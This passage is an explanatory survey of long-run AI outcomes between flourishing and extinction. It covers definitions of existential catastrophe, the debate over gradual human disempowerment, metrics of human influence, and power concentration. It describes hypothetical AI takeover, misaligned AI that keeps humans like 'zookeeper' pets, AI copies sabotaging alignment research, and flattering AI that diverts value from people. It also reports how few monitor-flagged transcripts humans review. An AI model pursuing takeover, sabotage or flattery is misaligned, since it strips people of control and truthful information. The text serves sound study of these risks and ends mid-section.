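# Outcomes of Advanced AI Between Flourishing and Extinction

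## What counts as an outcome between flourishing and extinction

Intermediate outcomes are long-run results of advanced artificial intelligence that are neither human extinction nor a near-best future. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, which is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. Most public argument concerns these two extremes. In an intermediate outcome, people could survive but lose their say in how the world runs, live for ever under an autocrat, or grow rich and contented while missing most of what they could have had. A disaster that kills a large part of humanity and then passes also falls between the extremes, but it is an event along the way rather than a long-run result.

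Most of these futures start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any human intellectual work, including improving AI. Whether AGI turns out well depends largely on alignment, which means making AI pursue goals that people would endorse. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described the aim as giving AI goals such that "in building their ideal world, they build ours too". He added that the people working on the problem have found it much harder than one might have thought.

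Suppose alignment partly works, and the AI systems that take over the economy, the armies and the courts care about people a little. Everyone has enough food, free housing and excellent medical care, and people fall in love, write novels and quarrel with their neighbours much as they do now. But no vote, strike or petition can ever affect how the AI systems govern. Has humanity succeeded or suffered a catastrophe?

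*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents something close to this as a likely result of building AGI soon. The essay argues that a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have no use for human labour, and so no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals. Keeping humanity alive and comfortable would take a tiny fraction of the matter within its reach, so even a slight regard for human welfare, perhaps picked up from training on human writing, would be enough for it to give people a good life. But humanity would get only a sliver of the roughly 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could settle. One commenter objected that this balance is very fragile, because AI systems with slightly less regard for people would let them die out, while systems with slightly more would share power.

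*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In three of them, people survive but have almost no control over the world. Under a "benevolent dictator", people know that an AI runs society and mostly approve. A "protector god" hides so well that many people doubt it exists and still feel in charge of their own destiny. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans around, who feel like caged animals and lament their fate. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between these three futures, even though people have about the same amount of control in each.

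The case looks like a rescue compared with extinction, but like an enormous loss compared with a civilisation that governs itself and decides what to do with the galaxies. The usual definition of existential catastrophe uses the second, more demanding comparison.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, gave its best-known definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). An existential risk threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs when either of these happens.

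Bostrom sorted these events into four classes with the help of an idea called technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly get:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off.
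- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a form so badly and irreparably flawed that it realises only a small part of the value open to it, or realises it only briefly.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later wrecks them.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts outcomes by what remains at the end: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). In the interview with Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with a ruined environment that reduces people to foraging forever, and dystopia with "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

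The two lists mostly overlap. Ord has no separate entry for subsequent ruination, because the final state is the same whether the fall comes early or late. The lists differ on comfortable futures. If everyone on Earth came to live as people do today in a pleasant middle-income city, and nothing ever improved after that, Bostrom's scheme would class the result as permanent stagnation, but it would be odd to call it a dystopia. The well-fed population under AI rule raises the same difficulty. If the AI systems used the galaxies for things of little worth, Bostrom's scheme would class the outcome as a flawed realisation. Ord's "little or no value" fits it only on the scale of the galaxies, and the residents would find it a strange description of their lives.

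A catastrophe can be existential without anybody dying. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) write in *Beyond Existential Risk* that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. One of their examples is a misaligned superintelligence that takes power, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that human extinction is not sufficient for existential catastrophe. The paper starts by defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, then refines the definition. Something will end humanity eventually, if only the heat death of the universe, so the extinction has to be premature. It also need not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into a different species. The same is true if other beings, including AI,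 replaced humans, provided that they had the intelligence and the capacity for experience that make humans matter from an impartial point of view. A footnote adds that even AI that feels nothing could replace humanity without catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well. The refined definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

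Someone with a particular attachment to human beings will reject this and count their disappearance as a catastrophe, whoever comes next. On the other side, Greaves notes that some moral views imply that even the complete extinction of intelligent life would not be enormously bad. These include views on which people who never exist lose nothing by it, views that give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, and views that focus on what humans do to animals. People who hold such views can still regard permanent world tyranny as one of the worst catastrophes.

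### Two yes-or-no questions

People often confuse extinction with existential catastrophe, and this does the most harm when they classify intermediate outcomes. A human population living under AI rule is grouped with utopia if the only question is whether humanity goes extinct, but it is probably grouped with extinction if the question is whether humanity suffers an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

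Some futures that differ greatly in value get the same answers to both questions. In a future that achieves 40% of the value of the best feasible one, humanity has not gone extinct and has arguably not lost its potential in any drastic way, so the answers are the same as for a future worth 95%. Yet if extinction is worth nothing, the 40% future is further from the 95% one than from extinction. MacAskill and Assadi raise this problem as an objection to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They ask why someone who already counts catastrophes that leave people alive should count only the drastic losses. It also follows that some intermediate outcomes are existential catastrophes and others are not.

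The same confusion affects forecasts. Globaia's *How It Could Go* collects figures for "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that advanced AI ends badly, and warns that the people supplying them are answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end humanity or permanently subjugate it, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. Someone certain that people will live comfortably under AI rule should put the chance that AI kills everyone at 0% and the chance that people lose control of it at 100%. A newspaper could report either number as that person's p(doom).

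Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, suggest saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means. They like the simple definition, which counts only extinctions, but show its limits with an example. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, watches everyone and allows no escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and the last people die. Under the simple definition, the catastrophe is the volcano, even though the regime did most of the damage.

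### How the verdict changes with the definition

Bostrom's definition depends on the word "potential", which is hard to define. Greaves tries out several readings on an invented case, *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a totalitarian government takes control of the world. Its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. Greaves asks whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe under each reading.

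If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, a permanent dictatorship does not destroy humanity's potential, because it only makes the best future very unlikely. Greaves thinks this definition is hopeless in general, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. But this definition assumes away the reason people fear permanent dictatorship, which is that they do not expect humanity to follow that course.

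Another approach defines an existential catastrophe by its results, as an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of the future. Under this definition, the takeover is 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe. If rebels win after three hundred years, it was never one, whatever the people living through it thought. The definition also includes some peculiar events. Helping a stranger across a road changes who meets whom and which children are born, and if one of those children founds a permanent tyranny, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably strange but not fatal to the definition, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome and it gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers.

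Greaves prefers a definition in terms of expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did before. The expected value of the future is the average of the values of all the ways it could go, each weighted by its probability. Call it B before the event in question, C once one supposes that the event happens, and X if one supposes that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

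(B − C) / (B − X) > α

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% and allows that 50% would be reasonable as well. Extinction serves as the yardstick, and an event qualifies by being nearly as bad, or worse.

To illustrate with made-up numbers for the dictatorship, let B be 100 and X be 0. Suppose the regime is worth 5 if it lasts, and a successful revolt, which has a 1% chance, restores the full 100. After the takeover, expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95. The loss is about 94%, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even though escape is possible. If the revolt then succeeds, expected value rises back up, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They also say that if the regime ends the last hope of escape, this is a second existential catastrophe. That is right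 when life under the regime is worth almost nothing, because the chance of escape was then almost all the value left. With the numbers above, losing that chance lowers expected value only from 5.95 to 5, which is far too small a loss to count.

Lock-in complicates this further. MacAskill and Assadi use the term for civilisation's entry into a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In a second case from Greaves, *Secret lock-in*, this happens without most people noticing. A dictatorship with powerful AI takes over for good, but only its inner circle knows that it is permanent. Everyone else keeps organising in the hope of ending it, until one day they find out. Most people would say the takeover was the catastrophe. But if we update probabilities on the news in the ordinary way, the discovery is an existential catastrophe too, because the news is so bad. Greaves therefore uses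 an operation called counterfactual imaging, which counts only what an event would bring about and leaves out what it is a sign of. The discovery then does not count as a catastrophe, because it reveals the lock-in but does not cause it.

Greaves's preferred definition covers events that bring about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. The word "permanent" rules out cases like *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, in which a sadist creates more tortured people this century than will probably live in all the time after 2200, then dies, and things return to normal. The loss of expected value could match that of extinction, although the future after 2200 is as good as ever. Greaves excludes such cases to keep the concept focused on the dangers that people actually worry about, but doesn't claim that the arguments for the definition are watertight.

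If the best feasible future is worth 100, extinction 0, and the future of the well-fed population under AI rule 10, the loss is 90% compared with the best that humanity could have done, which is how Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom. Greaves's definition compares this future with what one could have expected beforehand, so the label depends heavily on earlier prospects, even though daily life under AI rule is the same in every case. If the expected value was 50, the loss is 80%, which makes AI rule an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not with α at 90%. If it was 15, because war or a more hostile AI looked likely, the loss is a third and AI rule is not an existential catastrophe on either setting. If it was 5, AI rule doubles the expected value of the future and counts as a eucatastrophe.

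It also depends on the figure of 10, which is a moral judgement. Someone who cares mainly about contented lives on Earth might have chosen 90. Cremer and Kemp criticise the field for this in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that defining existential risk by lost value builds contested ethical assumptions into the definition. Greaves accepts that the concept is evaluative but doubts that a purely descriptive one would be better, because the only purely descriptive definitions proposed so far are about extinction, and those leave out too much.

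### Five dimensions

It is more useful to describe an outcome before judging it. Globaia maps 34 AI futures on two axes, how much control humans retain and how well they fare. These axes distinguish an AI that acts as a zookeeper from one that acts as a benevolent dictator. They do not distinguish a temporary loss of control from a permanent one, or a pleasant future confined to one planet from one that spans a galaxy. Five dimensions are enough for most purposes: survival, human influence, welfare, share of attainable value, and reversibility.

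Survival covers both how many people live through the change and whether humanity continues at all.

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways AI might disempower people. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The well-fed population has suffered disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Whether it is also dominated depends on whether AI systems must use their power over people or only have it. Bales's disenfranchisement concerns humanity as a whole, so a world under a single human dictator would not qualify, even though nearly everyone in it has lost all political influence. An account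 of human influence therefore has to record how many people share it as well as whether any human has it.

Welfare is how well life goes for those who are alive, while the share of attainable value compares the whole future with the best feasible one. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, rather than at a logical maximum. Everyone alive could be happy while the share stayed tiny, because there could have been vastly more happy lives, or far better ones. Moral views also differ most on this share. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, at peace, on a restored Earth. By common intuition, this utopia achieves a significant fraction of attainable value, but on a view where value keeps growing with the resources put to good use, it could achieve a negligible fraction.

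Reversibility is the chance that civilisation later escapes an outcome. It is about 1% for the dictatorship with the escape hatch, and lowest for lock-in.

The table shows where three cases fall on all five dimensions. The second case assumes a ruling group with AI good enough to keep it in power, and the third assumes a world of about 8 billion people.

| | Comfortable life under AI rule | Stable autocracy with rising incomes | Disaster that kills a fifth of humanity, then recovery |
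|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Everyone lives | Nearly everyone lives | About 1.6 billion people die; humanity continues |
| Human influence | None over the course of civilisation; plenty over private life | A few people have almost all of it | Badly weakened for a time, then regained |
| Welfare | High | Moderate and rising, at the rulers' discretion | Terrible for years, then back to its former level |
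| Share of attainable value | Small if the AI systems use the remaining resources for things of little worth | Anything from very low to high, depending on what the rulers want | Roughly what it was before the disaster |
| Reversibility | Close to none | Very low | High: civilisation regains its former options |

The disaster is by far the worst of the three for the people alive at the time, but neither yes-or-no question captures it, because humanity neither dies out nor loses its potential. The autocracy is the hardest to place. MacAskill and Assadi observe that a society under a permanent world dictator could be anything from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted, so rising incomes are very little evidence of how it would turn out in the long run.

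The rows also affect one another. Bales points out that many decisions today are made by people who care whether humanity continues, and that disenfranchisement removes this protection. In the comfortable world under AI rule, then, people would survive and live well only as long as the AI systems cared about them, and they could do nothing if the systems stopped caring.

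## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in one role after another. For example, a company replaces its accountants because software is cheaper, a ministry lets AI draft its regulations because the drafts are better, and a judge with a long backlog starts signing rulings that AI wrote. Nobody involved wants humanity to lose control, but choices like these could leave people comfortable and powerless under AI rule without anyone having seized power.

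The best-known argument for worrying about gradual loss of human influence is *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Most earlier work on existential risk from AI dealt with deliberate misuse or with AI systems that suddenly turn on people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that steady, unremarkable improvements in AI could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, even if no system ever plots against people.

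### The argument step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today.
2. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and a population that mostly consents, and ideas need people who pay attention to them and pass them on.
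3. AI will come to do most of these things better or more cheaply than people.
4. Once institutions can run without people, the pressure on them to serve people weakens.
5. Votes and purchases then lose their force too, because they depended on that pressure.
6. Failures in one system cause failures in the others, and the result could be permanent.

Most people live on wages, and businesses compete to sell them things. If AI does the work, those wages disappear, and people's spending no longer determines what the economy produces. People also stop deciding what to build and whom to lend to. Firms run by AI could increasingly trade chips, electricity and data with one another, until human consumers were a minor market.

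Ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so a movement that taught its members to stop eating or working would soon die out. But if AI systems write the songs, sermons and news, and other AI systems pass them on, ideas that are terrible for people could keep spreading. Tom Davidson calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

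States fund education and health care partly because healthy, skilled people pay more tax. Governments also fear strikes and revolts, and a ruler who wants to put down a protest needs soldiers who will obey. If governments get their revenue from AI firms and use machines in place of soldiers, only law, habit and goodwill are left to protect citizens.

A hypothetical government raises $1,000 billion a year, of which $700 billion comes from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If a tenth of the workforce stayed at home for a year, the treasury would lose about $70 billion, so ministers listen to workers. As companies start replacing staff with AI, revenue from wage taxes falls. Parliament makes up the shortfall by taxing AI firms, which is popular and pays for generous benefits. Twenty years later, five AI firms of equal size pay $900 billion of the $1,000 billion. Most of the rest comes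 from taxes on what people buy with their government benefits.

A strike now costs the treasury almost nothing, because hardly anyone has a job. If one of the five firms moves its data centres abroad, the treasury loses $180 billion. When the firms ask for a river to cool their machines, or for a law that lets AI systems sit on company boards, the finance ministry has strong reasons to agree. Training a nurse no longer pays for itself in later taxes. Voters can still throw the government out, but the next one will face the same financial incentives. Since benefits are most people's only income, what they can buy also depends on the state, so as their votes lose influence, they lose influence as consumers too.

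*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts instead with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. In this version, a distorted culture produces bad politics, which leads to lax regulation. This speeds up AI adoption, which distorts culture further. The paper's main evidence is the effect of social-media algorithms on politics, but researchers still dispute how large that effect has been.

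### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions serve people well enough for the disempowerment argument to apply. The argument assumes that people can still notice and correct mistakes, which may not hold. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre, they could not reliably make it happen, because courts and procedures protect the company. A defender of the argument can answer that even modest influence is worth keeping. But if ordinary people already have little influence, they have less to lose to AI, and the usual political channels are a poor means of preventing that loss.

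Oil states come closest to a natural experiment in what governments do when they don't need their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments spend heavily on services and jobs for citizens while giving them little say in politics. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses oil states to show what could happen to states that live off taxes on AI, but its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is far too sweeping. Norway also has a great deal of oil and is among the most democratic countries in the world, perhaps because its parliament and unions were strong before it found oil. So a state can provide for citizens whose work it doesn't need, and can even remain democratic.

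Pensioners are another difficult case for the argument. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to grow old themselves. But a working population pays for this spending and wants its parents to be looked after. Nobody knows how a state would treat its people if all of them lived on pensions.

### Could people live off capital and taxes?

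Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies they must lose economic power. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and they can have superhuman AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition could push their wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, which would leave them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own capital, because a human owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and then leave it alone.

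In a reply under the post, Kulveit gives three reasons for doubt. First, it is hard to own a slice of the whole economy while technology is transforming it, because the firms that will matter may not exist yet or may not sell shares to the public. Second, property and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them, so people would depend even more on an institution that has less and less reason to serve them. Third, income can belong to people in name only. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from medieval officials who collected customs for the king. Kings once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but now they have essentially no say in the taxes or how the money is spent.

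Davidson asks why the state would matter more than it does today, since property already depends on it completely. A good answer is that a worker who loses all her savings today can still earn wages. In an economy without wages, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who has nothing to fall back on if she loses her pension.

Ownership is also very uneven. Davidson says that only a small fraction of humans would own enough capital to earn a significant income from it, and concludes that the economic argument points strongly towards power concentration among humans. If he is right, owning capital would protect the owners, and everyone else would depend on taxes or charity.

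Kulveit compares many of these exchanges to a "shell game", because people answer a concern about one system by appealing to another. When people hear that automation will destroy wages, they often reply that the state will redistribute income. Told that states will have less reason to do so, they say that democratic culture will prevent the worst. Told that culture could drift as well, they look for an economic or political remedy. Kulveit finds this pattern especially common among specialists in one of the three fields. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three systems are coming to depend less on people at the same time, so none can be relied on to make up for the others.

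This is a fair criticism of anyone who simply assumes that another system will cope, but it doesn't show that the economy, culture and the state must all fail. Davidson asks why the three would not keep one another healthy, given that they start out in reasonable shape. For instance, a country could use tax revenue from AI to give every citizen a stake in the market while workers still had the power to insist on it. People would then have an income that did not depend on each year's budget.

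### Who would control culture?

AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but Davidson expects people with money to remain the main customers. They can refuse to pay for things that harm them. Some will fall for addictive products and visibly do badly, but the next generation will copy those who flourish.

Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. His example is people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous accounts on X. They have almost no economic power and live on what X pays them for posts, yet Kulveit says they influence what Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer, thinks. The example shows that influence over a rich man can be very cheap, but that also weakens Kulveit's argument, because people can then afford it too. Another commenter on Davidson's post suggests that groups friendly to humans might stay influential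 while funding just 1% of AI-made content, since there is a limit to how engaging content can get and people may prefer content that is on their side.

### Would the people in charge lose power too?

Davidson's main complaint is that the paper does not explain how the most powerful people would lose control. A few countries and companies lead in AI. If their AI systems are aligned, their leaders will have truthful advisers far more intelligent than any human. These advisers would warn the leaders that they were losing control, and the leaders are few enough to make a deal with one another. He thinks scenarios in which every human loses power despite aligned AI are coherent, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

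Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people control a state or a large corporation even now, and thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like its servant. He argues that if the US government's AI systems serve the government as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asks in response why the officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

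Both sides cite the history of the British monarchy. Kulveit notes that the government does many things in the monarch's name over which the monarch has no say. A commenter objects that the monarchy's loss of power was not peaceful: Charles I was executed, Parliament drove out James II, and later kings gave up their remaining powers with these examples in mind. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like an AI takeover. The aristocracy is a better comparison. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, points out that English aristocrats owned all the land and had all the connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Even so, many of them stayed rich, and the industrialists who overtook them had ambitions of their own, which aligned AI systems would not have.

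Competition could push even leaders who understand the danger to hand control to AI systems. Suppose a company head can stay rich and powerful for a hundred years by giving an AI system free rein, provided it keeps everything afterwards. Some will accept, their firms will outgrow the others, and more cautious rivals will have to accept similar terms or go out of business. Whether this would happen depends on how hard it is for a small number of governments and companies to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them.

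### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. In these scenarios, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people in real societies fight over technology by forming movements and countermovements, and that countries take different paths. People also respond to what they expect, so a conflict over AI could break out long before AI can replace everyone.

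Jedlička is right that a forecast without politics is incomplete. But mass movements usually rely on strikes, boycotts and refusal to obey, which work because someone needs the people who use them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where influence comes from, resistance is strong early on and weak later. This timing also matters for Davidson's suggestion that much of the work on the problem can wait. He argues that people can study a gradual process as it unfolds, with help from powerful AI, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can react. Kulveit answers that by the time such help is available, weaker AI will already have spread through the institutions that build AI and made people less relevant there.

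### Is this only misalignment under another name?

Davidson sees gradual disempowerment as a useful way to look at misalignment and power concentration rather than as a third danger. Kulveit replies that this depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks gradual disempowerment can still happen if aligned AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. If aligned AI instead does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, the definition itself rules the problem out. The dispute is partly about this definition, but the two also disagree on substance, because Davidson says that with AI aligned in the weaker sense he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

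He also tries to make the strongest opposing case. In his scenario, about twenty companies in several rival blocs develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The systems do not seek power, but they are not quite on people's side. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths. To stay competitive, people deploy systems that pass on a little value to their owners and divert more than 99% to ends that are worthless to humans. Ideologies develop in which this counts as progress. Nobody starves, but humanity wastes nearly everything it could have had.

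Davidson found this story more convincing than he expected but still doubts it. One reason is that culture would have to change enormously without older people dying and making room for new ideas. He also thinks AI that is only somewhat misaligned may not stay that way. Millions of copies, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person, would work on alignment for years. They would probably either solve it or sabotage the work. If they sabotaged it, the threat would be ordinary AI takeover.

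Handing decisions to AI might not be a loss. Davidson writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, airline passengers choose their destination without flying the plane, and they would lose something important only if they could no longer choose a different one.

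### Extinction, poverty or comfortable irrelevance

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and power shrinks, though their lives may well improve. In absolute disempowerment, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" and may not be able to feed themselves.

People will become poorer if their share of economic output falls faster than the economy grows. Suppose people now receive all of the economy's output, and it grows a hundredfold. If their share drops to 1%, they have as much in total as before. If it drops to 0.01%, they have a hundredth of what they had, and many will die. AI firms would also bid against people for land, water and electricity, which could make food expensive even if phones and furniture cost almost nothing. Poverty is most likely for people who own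 no capital and live in countries without AI firms to tax.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls gradual disempowerment the default course even if each AI system is aligned to its user and developer, and he thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long. Davidson finds extinction harder to believe, because people who can see their own deaths coming have strong reason to cooperate to prevent them. They have much less reason to fight over distant galaxies they would never have visited, so humans could more easily end up comfortable but without influence than extinct.

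A gradual loss of human influence could still be an existential catastrophe if it lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. If a country lets AI run its hospitals, courts and power grid but could take them back within five years, its people are not permanently disempowered. To take them back, the country would need people who still know how to do the work, and security forces and AI systems that obey the order to return control.

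### Measuring human influence

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that there are no widely accepted metrics for this kind of loss. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, they propose some based on coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can together settle a question, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

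In a bank committee of five people that approves loans by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. There are ten such coalitions, all entirely human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one all-human coalition remains. If they take three, the two remaining humans can't approve a loan without an AI system's vote, while the three AI systems can approve one by themselves.

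Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which human influence shrinks: fewer people take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems choose which options reach the people who decide. Counting the humans on a committee would not reveal the third. All five members could be human even if an AI system had rejected 990 of 1,000 applicants before they met. In the model, the process ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a human dictator's inner circle or a group of AI systems, so one also has to know who its members are.

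Counting how much people use AI is easier than measuring their influence, but less informative. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who lets AI write all her code may be more powerful than before. The essay suggests asking users, checking whether people can still predict how a system will behave, and putting deliberate mistakes into the work that human supervisors approve. A supervisor who approves a loan that breaks the bank's own rules, for example, is only rubber-stamping it. A commenter adds that such tests miss supervisors who notice an error but keep quiet for fear of liability. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes combining several indicators into one number, as existing indices do for countries' democracy or human development. A single number would attract attention, but it could stay the same while workers lost power and another group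 gained it.

The most widely quoted economic figure is the share of income that goes to workers. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in the United States it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The argument predicts such a fall, but AI is probably not the main cause. The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The Federal Reserve's Barr dates the decline from 2001, in a speech covered in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the latest figures largely predate the AI boom. Workers' share of income also doesn't measure who receives the rest or whether governments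 still respond to voters. A sudden drop to 40%, with AI firms paying a growing part of all taxes, would be much better evidence for the argument.

AI companies have gone furthest in replacing their own staff with AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies disclose. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. AI led under 1% of research and development work there in February 2026 and 26% in August. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to train or release a model.

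These figures support the claim that AI can replace people quickly once it is good enough, first at doing the work and then at checking it. They cannot show that anyone has lost influence, because the companies' leaders may be getting more of what they want than ever. Software is also unusually easy to automate, and each company chooses what to publish and how to count it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of AI on individual users. Two of its authors also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. It used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really theirs, or with actions that went against their values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common serious problem, at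 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. There were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never come back to say so.

Moderate or severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these conversations more favorably than average. The high ratings are worrying because companies train their models partly on what users like. The upward trend is weaker evidence, since the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. Sharma and colleagues also stress that they measured something different from gradual disempowerment, which is structural and more permanent. For example, a person could think clearly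 and follow her own values in every conversation with an AI, yet live in a country where her vote has no effect.

None of these data sets measures whether people could take back the work they have handed over. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test this directly. A hospital could switch off its scheduling AI for a week and see whether the staff can still run the wards.

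## Lasting control by a small group of people

Power concentration means that a few people gain lasting control of a country or the world because AI obeys them. In gradual disempowerment, presidents and company heads lose influence along with everyone else, whereas in power concentration one of them, or a small group, ends up with nearly all of it. Tom Davidson thinks power concentration is the more likely danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a single person take over even an established democracy.

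Inequality alone doesn't amount to power concentration. The founder of an AI company could own half the factories in a country and still lose elections, lawsuits and disputes over her taxes. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, discusses the fear that AI will make human labour worthless and divide people into a permanent overclass and underclass. He thinks this could not last in a democracy, because fear and dislike of AI already unite voters of both American parties, and those voters would force the government to act, but he is more worried that the country might stop being a democracy.

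Ordinary authoritarianism is closer to power concentration, but an ordinary dictator depends on generals, police and clerks who may desert him. An AI takeover differs because the AI systems act against the will of the people who built or governed them. A human coup and an AI takeover could look identical from the street, with robots around the parliament building in both cases, but only in the coup could a person order the robots to leave.

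### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler who wants to do something outrageous needs soldiers, officials and workers to go along with it, and any of them can refuse, leak the plan or quit. Davidson and colleagues mention the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor.

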